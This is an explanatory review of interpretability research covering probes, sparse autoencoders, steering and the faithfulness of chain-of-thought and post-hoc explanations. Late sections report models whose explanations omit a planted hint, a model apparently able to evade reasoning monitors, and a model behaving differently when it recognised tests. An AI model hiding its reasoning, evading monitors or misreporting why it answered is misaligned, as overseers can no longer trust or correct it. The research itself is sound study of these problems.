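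A probe can also correctly detect information in an activation that the network has no use for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, built cases where they knew in advance that the information was useless to the network. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From about 393,000 pairs of sentences, they kept the roughly 70,000 in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Telling past from present doesn't help a network trained on these pairs. For comparison, they trained a second network on the same number of pairs from the full data, then probed both networks on sentences in either tense.

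For one type of network, the probe identified the tense 82.8% of the time when the network was trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9% after ordinary training. Guessing would get 50%. The study repeated the test for whether the subject was singular or plural, and for whether the object was. Across four types of network and all three properties, restricting the training data lowered the probe's accuracy by at most 2.6 percentage points.

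Much of the information seems to have come from the word vectors, which another system had learned earlier from a large body of text. When the same type of network started from random word vectors instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the training task involved tense.

The filtering was imperfect because the team's automatic labels for tense agreed with an established set only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably stayed in. A second experiment avoided this problem by using artificial data. The network had to decide whether two strings of a's and b's start with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a c at a random place in a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Detection got worse when the network had fewer numbers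 to store each string in, which suggests that networks keep irrelevant information partly because they have room for it.

### Amnesic probing

To find out whether a network uses a property, one can remove the property and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this as follows:

1. Train a linear probe w to predict the property from the activations h.
2. Remove the part of each activation that lies along w, by computing h′ = (I − ww^T/||w||²)h, where I is the identity matrix. Now w · h′ = 0 for every input, so this probe has nothing left to read.
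3. Train a new probe on h′ and remove its direction too. Repeat until a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the result through the rest of the network and measure how much its predictions change.
5. Do the same with an equal number of random directions, since removing anything at all may do damage.

A layer with two entries shows why the third step matters. Let z be the property and n something unrelated, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The layer computes h = (z + n, n), and the network outputs the sum of the entries, z + 2n, which depends on z. The probe w = (1, −1) reads z perfectly, because the first entry minus the second is z. Projecting out w replaces both entries with their average, z/2 + n, but their sum is still z + 2n, so this test alone would wrongly suggest that the network doesn't use z. A second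 probe, applied after the projection, can still get z right 75% of the time. Removing its direction, (1, 1), leaves (0, 0) for every input. This changes the output, but it removes n as well as z.

Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT's last layer, which the model uses to predict words. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly. This figure is high because the input in this experiment included the words BERT was predicting. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

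| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
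| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Amnesic Probing reports practically no rank correlation between a probe's accuracy for a property and the damage to BERT's word predictions when that property is removed (less than 0.1 in size, p = 0.87). This result calls for caution because it rests on only six properties, and raw accuracy doesn't account for how easy a label is to guess. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, but always giving the most common label would be right 86% of the time. When the properties are ranked by the probe's gain over that baseline, the rank correlation with the damage is 0.77, though this is also uncertain with six cases. Ranking the properties by the number of directions removed gives exactly the same order as ranking them by damage. For grammatical dependencies, the method removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing as many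 random directions did nearly as much harm.

The results for phrases are better evidence. A probe identified where phrases start far more accurately than guessing would, yet removing that information from the last layer did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words. When the words were hidden, as in BERT's training, removal lowered accuracy by about one point, slightly more than random removal did. The researchers suspect that BERT uses phrase boundaries mainly in earlier layers.

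They also found that when words were hidden from BERT, part of speech mattered most to its predictions around the third layer and at the twelfth, although probes could read it accurately only towards the end of the network. So the layer where a probe does best may not be where the network relies on the property. The effect of removing part-of-speech information also varied greatly by type of word. BERT's accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on words such as "the" and "a", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

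### Removing everything and nothing else

In the two-number example, one round of removal left some of z behind, and two rounds destroyed n. Elazar and colleagues ran into both problems with BERT. When they removed part of speech from one of its first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers still recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. To check whether they had removed anything else, they gave the true labels back to the model and retrained its last step. This restored word prediction for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical dependencies, so removing those had also removed other information.

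Canby and colleagues call the first requirement completeness and the second selectivity (a different use of the word from Hewitt and Liang's). They measure both with validation probes, which they train on separate data and apply to the edited activation. Suppose an edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one. Its completeness is

completeness = 1 − distance between the validation probe's answer and "certainly plural"

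Selectivity depends in the same way on how little the edit changes a probe's answer about another property, such as the number of the noun before the verb. The overall score is the harmonic mean of completeness (C) and selectivity (S), 2CS/(C + S), which is low if either is low. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective but has a completeness of zero, so its overall score is zero.

They tested six methods on BERT with sentences like the one about the boy and the keys. Every method traded one requirement off against the other, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that replace a value, for example singular with plural, were much more reliable than methods that erase the property, including the one used in amnesic probing. Nonlinear edits worked better in early and middle layers, and linear edits worked better in later layers. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024)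 gives a reason to be wary of simply using stronger edits. These may remove more of the property but also damage more of everything else, so nobody can tell which of the two changed the behaviour.

Canby and colleagues judge the edits using additional probes, so their scores share some of the weaknesses of probing. For example, a validation probe may miss information that later layers can still use. But the edits with better scores also changed BERT's choice of verb more, which is encouraging because that result doesn't depend on the probes alone.

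A causal claim from such an experiment therefore assumes that the property is in the part of the activations the researcher edits, that the edit removes all of it, and that the change in behaviour comes from removing the property and not from something else the edit disturbed by accident. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should state these assumptions openly.

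### Othello-GPT

The best-known case where a probe did lead to something the network uses involves the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on lists of moves from Othello games. They gave it no rules or picture of the board, but it learned to predict legal moves almost without error. They then trained probes to read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was empty, black or white. Nonlinear probes did this very well, and far better than on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

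The researchers then went beyond the ordinary evidence from probing. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the probe decoded a different disc there, and let the remaining layers run. The network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the edited board, even when no legal sequence of moves could produce that board. A network that only remembered which moves tend to follow which would have had no relevant patterns to use for those boards, so this is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from something very close to the board the probe decoded.

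*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes work very well if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. Adding a vector along a direction found by these probes was enough to change the network's moves. Earlier linear probes, which used the labels "black" and "white", had done much worse. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success, but these probes failed because they were trained to predict the wrong variable, and one could have wrongly concluded that the network stores the board in a complicated form.

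Othello is an unusually favourable setting because its rules determine both the list of variables that matter and the correct response to every edit. Nobody has such a list for a language model that answers medical questions.

### Directions that detect and directions that steer

If a probe's direction is the one a network uses, adding it to the activations should shift the network's behaviour to match. Researchers call this steering, and they have tried it with many concepts, including whether a statement is true. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering in *AxBench*, a benchmark that uses two sizes of Google's open model Gemma 2. For detection, they measured how well each method distinguished texts with a concept from texts without it. For steering, a language model graded whether the output expressed the concept, still followed the instruction and read fluently.

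The best detector was also one of the simplest, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. Linear probes detected concepts almost as well, but their directions were considerably worse for steering the model than the difference in averages. Neither method steered nearly as well as asking for the concept in the prompt.

In the two-number layer, the probe detects z perfectly, but adding its direction to the activations doesn't change the output. That direction was (1, −1), and adding any multiple of it to h leaves the sum of the entries, and therefore the output, unchanged. The average activation is (1, 0) when z is +1 and (−1, 0) when z is −1. Adding the difference, (2, 0), to an activation with z = −1 gives the activation the network would have computed for z = +1 with the same n, and raises the output by 2. The probe needs its second entry only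 to cancel out n. In general, a probe's weights depend on the other variation they must cancel out as well as on the property being detected, so they need not point in the direction the activations move when that property changes.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) found a similar split among features from sparse autoencoders, which find directions without labels. They scored each feature on how well it tracked something in the input and on how predictably it changed the output. Features rarely scored high on both. When they dropped the features with little effect on the output, steering worked two to three times as well.

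## Are sparse autoencoder features the parts a network computes with?

A probe can only find a property that someone has already thought of and labelled, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. Researchers train it on a network's activations and get a dictionary of thousands of features, many of which a person can name. Some hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the variables the network uses. Such a dictionary would also help the analyst in the toy example, who never thought of looking for the variable *a*.

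### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

It would be simpler to read the neurons one by one, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more features than a layer has neurons by giving each feature its own direction. With two neurons, a network could represent three features by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then changes with all three features and the second with two of them, so neither has a single meaning. In general, the hypothesis treats an activation x as a sum

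x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a_m f_m

where the f's are feature directions, m is much larger than the number of neurons, and most of the coefficients a are zero for any given input.

An SAE tries to recover the directions and coefficients from the activations alone. It is a small network with one very wide hidden layer, often 16 to 64 times as wide as the activation:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

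The function σ sets negative values to zero. Each entry of z says how strongly one feature fires, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimises

loss = ||x − x̂||² + λ Σ_j z_j

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty. A larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. The directions must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the z's smaller. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

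The SAE's loss depends only on the activations at one layer, not on how later layers use them. Reconstructing h2, which the toy network doesn't use, therefore reduces the loss as much as reconstructing h1.

### Why a low loss does not single out one dictionary

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) uses coloured shapes to show how sparsity can favour the wrong features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes by six perpendicular directions of length 1, and every input has one colour and one shape. The activation for a blue square is blue + square. A dictionary with the six true features reconstructs it perfectly with two features firing at 1, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ, where λ is the penalty's weight. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, also reconstructs it perfectly, but with a single feature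 in the direction (blue + square)/√2 firing at √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41λ. The training objective is therefore lower for the nine combinations, although the network in the example uses six variables.

Fixing the number of active features at two doesn't solve the problem. Adding any vector v to all three colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions gives a new dictionary that reconstructs everything as well as the old one, because (blue + v) + (square − v) = blue + square. The "blue" feature fires on the same inputs in each of these dictionaries, so researchers would give it the same label. But if they steered with it, they would add v to the activations along with blue.

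Mathematicians have long known of this problem in the general theory of sparse dictionaries. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that even with noiseless data, the true dictionary can be identified only under strong assumptions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries that SAEs learn meet such conditions.

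In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true features they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, added up about 20 at a time to make each activation, and gave four SAE designs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the true directions. One of them found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to recover the features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

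If several dictionaries fit about equally well, two training runs that differ only in their random starting point (the seed) may find different features. This happens in large SAEs, where Paulo and Belrose found that runs shared only about 30% of their features, according to *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Smaller dictionaries are more stable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) matched 91.8% of features across seeds in a dictionary of 512, 87.0% in one of 4,096 and 54.5% in one of 32,768. With just 15 features, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) matched 93.3%.

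### What the score of an automatic label measures

Nobody can inspect tens of thousands of features by hand, so researchers ask language models to label them. Following a typical procedure, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 passages that most strongly activated a feature and asked GPT-4o-mini for a short label, such as "math expressions". They gave this label to a separate copy of the model, along with 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and asked it to sort them into the two groups. The label's score is the share of passages the second copy classified correctly, so guessing would score 0.5.

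The score measures whether a description predicts when a feature fires. Joshi and colleagues put this kind of evidence on the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation because it doesn't show whether the feature has any causal role. In the toy network, the label "mentions a weapon" would get a perfect score for h2.

### Features in networks with random weights

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, gave SAEs the same kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues had given saliency maps. They trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on versions of these models with random weights, some of which kept the trained word vectors. As a control, they fed the trained models a new random vector for every occurrence of every word. They labelled 100 features from each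 SAE and asked a language model to judge, from the label, whether the right words were marked in a passage.

The scores for trained and random models were similar in many settings, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained versions, but the gap narrowed in larger models.

For example, one feature from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model fires on the word "trainers" in passages about a tennis club, medical simulators and running shoes. A label for such a feature is easy to write and check, but the network has learned nothing about trainers. The SAE has picked up differences between words that random weights preserve, as the probes of Méloux and colleagues did.

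Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's firing was spread over different words. In the random models, firing mostly stayed concentrated on one or a few words at every depth. In the trained models, it spread more widely in later layers, and some features fired on many different words and still fitted their labels well. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) supports this difference with another measure. It also obtained high label scores on a random version of GPT-2, but the features did not recur when the SAE was retrained with another seed.

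Trained networks differ from random ones on stricter measures. This doesn't contradict Heap and colleagues, who objected only to using average label scores as evidence of learned features. But as with saliency maps and probes, a difference from random networks doesn't show that the trained network uses the feature.

Korznikov and colleagues approached the same problem from the other side. They kept the language model trained (Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters) and made part of the SAE random. One version had fixed random feature directions and another had fixed random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature fires. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, training could move each direction only a limited way from its random start. At their best, these versions came close to fully trained SAEs:

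| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Accuracy of a probe on the single best feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To edit a fact, researchers replaced the values of selected features in the activation at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", then checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still gave French as its language. A good score on this test is evidence from an intervention, but a partly random dictionary also scored well.

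Korznikov and colleagues' claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong for the more random versions. The soft-frozen version can still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With directions fixed completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the SAE explained 58% of the variance instead of 85%. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. The probing result is harder to dismiss, because fixed random directions equalled the trained SAE at one setting (both 0.70). They suggest that among tens of thousands of features, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance. They present these results as a criticism of the tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

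### Larger and smaller dictionaries

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones.

If adding a feature from a larger SAE lowers a smaller SAE's reconstruction error, the feature must carry information the smaller SAE had missed, whereas a higher error means the SAE now represents the same thing twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to lower the error. By this threshold, 657 of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary were missing from the smallest. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE's error was 3.29 on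 inputs where it fired, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. New features kept appearing at each doubling of dictionary size tested, up to 12,288.

Other features in the larger dictionaries were more specific versions of features in the smaller ones. Earlier researchers had seen a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into three features that fire separately on letters in base64, digits in base64, and base64 that encodes plain text. But Leask and colleagues also found features that each closely resembled several features in the smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square".

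To break such features down, they trained a second SAE, with 2,304 "meta-features", on the directions of a 49,152-feature dictionary. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into meta-features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. To test these decompositions, they showed GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a feature's meta-features and asked it which of five features the descriptions belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

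The missing features are good evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete. The Einstein result is weaker evidence that the network computes with "scientist" and "German" instead of "Einstein". The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and its objective also rewards sparsity, so its result can't show which description the network uses. To find out, one would have to test whether later layers respond to the parts separately.

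The features found by dictionaries of different sizes also overlap more than the title of Leask and colleagues' paper suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 48% to 73% of the features in a dictionary, depending on its size, had a match in every larger one. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and keeping whichever suits the task.

### SAE probes against plain probes

If sparse features were close to a network's own concepts, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labels are few or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. They mainly used Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average firing differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on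 them. They compared these probes with five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations.

They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. SAE probes beat the alternatives on only 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers used validation data to choose the best probe for each task, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on the test data fell slightly. SAE probes did not improve average performance when training data was scarce or classes were unbalanced, and they did no better than plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

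A team at Anthropic had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues found that reading all tokens raised the SAE probes' share of wins to 19.6%. That share fell to 8.7% when they also gave the ordinary probes a good way to read all tokens.

They tested distribution shift on eight tasks by translating the test texts, altering names or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". This feature alone had an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Removing other features that a language model rated as irrelevant raised the probe's AUC by 0.024, so irrelevant features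 were not the main problem.

The label described the feature too broadly and would have misled a user who relied on it. It is less clear whether the SAE was also wrong about the network. Gemma may have a separate variable for the English phrase, in which case only the label was wrong, or the SAE may have split a broader variable into pieces. Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that even a perfect list of the network's features might help a probe only a little, since a plain probe can learn the relevant direction from labeled examples. Their results are therefore much stronger evidence against using SAEs for this kind of classification than against the features being real.

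### What the evidence supports

An SAE feature is a direction, so researchers can ablate it or steer with it and see what happens. Such an experiment can show that a particular feature is not idle like h2, and Arad and colleagues chose features for steering this way. But the editing results of Korznikov and colleagues show that such interventions can succeed without using the network's own features.

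Kantamneni and colleagues list three cases where sparse features helped with a practical task. Researchers used them to remove a bias from a classifier, to find undesirable features in a model that rates answers, and to stop a model from writing a certain kind of code when they had few labelled examples. Each study covered a single case, and the comparisons with other methods varied in rigour. The negative results on probing and steering count against sparse features, as does Google DeepMind's decision to give SAEs lower priority after its own tests on a safety-related task.

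The best-supported defence of SAEs is that they suggest hypotheses nobody had thought to test. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a feature for full stops could separate the two with an AUC of 0.82. They then found that ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. Another feature seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences that a standard dataset listed as grammatical. When three language models were used to classify 1,000 of that dataset's sentences by vote, the results differed from its labels on 25%.

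The researchers later used logistic regression to find both problems too, by looking at the texts that most activated the probe. An SAE still has an advantage here, because it gives many separate candidates, already labeled on public websites, while a plain probe gives one direction per task. Researchers who build attribution graphs, which trace influence from feature to feature through a model, also start from such candidates. For the toy analyst, such a list of candidates could well include a, but the artificial data suggest that it would often be missing if dangerous requests were rare.

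## Can explanations in words be taken as the model's reasoning?

Someone has to label a sparse feature before anyone can read it, but language models also produce signals that are already sentences. Many current models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, and almost any chat model will explain an answer afterwards if a user asks. Researchers have also built tools that translate activations into words.

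An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the network did. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that when a model explains an answer it has already given, it computes the explanation separately, starting from a text that contains the answer. Nothing guarantees that this computation uses whatever produced the answer, and it could construct a plausible story from the question and answer alone. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful because the model writes it first and then draws on it while answering.

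### Planting a hint

To check an explanation, researchers need to know at least one real cause of the answer, so they put one in the prompt. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can leave out a biasing feature of the prompt that demonstrably drove the answer. A 2025 Anthropic study extended this to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Eftekharizadeh, the study found that these models acknowledged using a hint in only a minority of cases.

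Eftekharizadeh applied the method to explanations that models give after answering. The test used 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with an added sentence saying that a domain expert had concluded that the answer was (X), where X was always wrong. Each model answered every question with and without this sentence:

effect of the hint = P(answer is X, with hint) − P(answer is X, without hint)

The subtraction matters because the models chose X about 22% of the time without the hint. They then had to complete a text that included the question of why they chose X.

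| Model | Effect of the hint (percentage points) | Explanations crediting the hint | Same, when the model followed the hint | Same, when it resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% | 1.84% | 1.12% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% | 0.53% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% | 3.12% | 16.70% |

These counts are fairly reliable. Eftekharizadeh read every explanation that a keyword search had flagged, screened the rest, and found only eight missed mentions in 8,464 explanations. Seven of those were cut off just before naming the expert, because the explanations stopped at 48 tokens. Longer explanations might have mentioned the hint more often.

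Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert far more often when it resisted the hint than when it followed it, probably to disagree. So whether the model mentions the expert isn't good evidence of whether the hint affected its answer. The test also can't give a general rate of unfaithfulness, since most questions don't include a false hint that changes the answer two-thirds of the time.

When an explanation omits the hint, it is also unclear whether the computation behind the explanation used the hint without naming it or did not use it at all. Either way, the explanation misinforms a user who wants to know why the model chose X.

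### Cutting and editing the written reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether changing a model's chain of thought changes its answer. In this kind of test, a researcher deletes the last few steps or changes a number in one, then has the model answer from the altered text. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the original steps. If it changes, the text has a causal effect on the answer.

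The two tests can give different results for the same chain of thought. Suppose a hint favours option B, and the model writes three arguments for B and then chooses it, without mentioning the hint. If deleting the arguments changes the answer, the text passes the editing test. But the hint may have determined which arguments the model wrote. In that case, the chain of thought is part of the mechanism but an incomplete description of it.

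There is good reason to expect written steps to matter on hard tasks, because a transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence before producing the next token. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, note that a model can get past this limit only by writing intermediate results into the text and reading them back. If a network can do three successive steps per token and a problem needs 30, some intermediate results must pass through the text, so the chain of thought can't be only an explanation added after the computation is finished.

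This argument doesn't show that the text contains every important step, or that its words have their usual meaning to the network. It also applies to fewer tasks as models improve. Gurnee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considers written reasoning very useful for monitoring current models. He doesn't expect that to last, because larger models can do more in a single pass through their layers.

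In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the reasoning of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI said Astra could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, based largely on tests in which the model was instructed to evade them. It also said the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need less reasoning, as one would expect if hard tasks require the model to write out its steps.

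Astra also uses a looped transformer, which passes activations through the same layers repeatedly so that the model can do more steps of computation without writing more text. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

### Translating activations into words

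If some reasoning doesn't appear in the text, researchers can try to read it from the model's activations. One method inserts an activation into a prompt and has the model describe it. Another fine-tunes a language model to answer questions about activations. Barez and colleagues call such a model an activation verbaliser. A natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description, then tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone.

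These tools can describe relationships between concepts without anyone choosing the concepts beforehand. But Gurnee and colleagues warn that they may confabulate descriptions that have no basis in the activation. A language model can write a fluent sentence about almost anything, so fluency is not evidence of accuracy. Training on reconstruction gives some protection against confabulation, but like the loss of a sparse autoencoder, it rewards a description for preserving information that later layers may never use.

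Gurnee and colleagues propose a more limited tool, the Jacobian lens, which produces a ranked list of single tokens. It is based on how a small change to an activation h at layer ℓ and position t would change the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. They average this effect over positions and a thousand prompts to get one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

token scores = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

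Here W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into a score for each token, and norm is the rescaling it applies first. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and applies W_U directly to the earlier activation. Suppose a middle layer represents "spider" by the direction (1, 0), and later layers rotate this into (0, 1), from which the model produces the word. The logit lens measures "spider" along (0, 1) at every layer, so it misses the word in the middle layer. The Jacobian lens applies the rotation first, so it detects "spider" there.

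Like a gradient saliency map, the lens uses derivatives, but it averages them over many contexts, so it doesn't depend on the prompt. It shows which words an activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging separates a general tendency from an effect that occurs in just one context, but opposite effects can cancel out, as they did for h2 in the altered toy network.

### When the words in the lens affect the answer

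In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish or another language. The language's name appeared in the lens about equally often regardless of the task. The researchers then swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" as the model read the question, leaving the rest of each activation unchanged.

| Task | Result of the swap |
|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
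| Name a famous author in the language | García Márquez becomes Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

The same readable word therefore affected some answers but not others. The swap shows that it would be a mistake to credit the model's fluent Spanish to the word "Spanish" that appeared in the lens while it continued the passage. The experiment covered only eight passages, but the difference between the tasks was nearly complete.

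Other swaps changed a step of reasoning that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the model was asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8, and "spider" appeared in the lens. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden step like this, random swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

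The direction for "spider" might partly contain the answer 8, in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves. Swapping the hidden step took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model used the animal before it had worked out the number.

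They also tested whether other representations of the same concept would work as well. For 90 questions, they estimated the hidden concept's direction from average activations, without the lens, and split it into a part made of a few lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the concept's lens directions at their original values. Most of the decodable information about the concept was therefore in a part that had little effect on the answer by itself.

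In a broader test, the team removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. Sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions were almost unaffected, but accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell close to zero in the heaviest version of the test. Performance on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold internally. This directly supports treating the text as part of the mechanism, although writing more steps may also give a damaged model more chances to correct itself.

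Nanda and two collaborators tried to reproduce the main results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. They reproduced the multilingual results but not those on arithmetic or on planning rhymes in poetry, possibly because they made mistakes or because the model is less capable. On factual questions with a hidden step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the step, so these results can't rule out the objection about "spider" and 8. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy and still finds the overall evidence for a shared store of intermediate results compelling.

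The evidence is weaker for some of the more striking examples. The lens showed words related to prompt injection (instructions planted in a text to hijack a model) when Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results. It also showed "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code. These results only record which words appear, and the Spanish experiment shows that such words may have no effect on the task. Gurnee and colleagues did intervene in some safety tests. When they removed signs that a model had recognised a test, the model sometimes behaved harmfully. Nanda warns that this may simply have stopped the model from writing certain words, which would then change the rest of its response.

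The lens can also miss things. It has no single entry for a concept that takes several tokens, and it can list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that training could make a harmful behaviour automatic, so that it bypasses these directions, much as the continuation in Spanish did. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache cite earlier work by the Anthropic group in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it used. They see a parallel with people, who often give fictitious accounts of their own mental processes.

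Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for suggesting explanations of strange behaviour, and less so for confirming them.

### Testing whether an explanation uses the hint

The experiments with the lens don't show whether the computation behind a later explanation uses what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh tested this by comparing two prompts that differed only in which wrong option the expert recommended. The answer in the text stayed X, so any change could affect only the explanation. The proposed standard pairs each piece of evidence with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about which option the hint named.

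One experiment copied activations from the model's processing of the question into its processing of the explanation. This shifted the probabilities for the explanation's next word by 0.194 on the study's scale. Activations from the prompt with the other hint shifted them by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from the insertion itself and is not good evidence that the explanation uses the hint. Another experiment looked for a few components responsible for the hint's influence on the explanation, but the influence was too weak to locate them reliably.

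In the main experiment, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions to predict which option the hint named. In Llama-3.2-3B, these explained about 95% of the variance in how activations changed with the hint. Eftekharizadeh then erased the relevant direction and measured how far the next-word probabilities moved towards those produced by the other hint, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint itself. The result was 0.0028, which is small but clearly above zero, and clearly larger than the result for random directions that matched the general spread of the activations.

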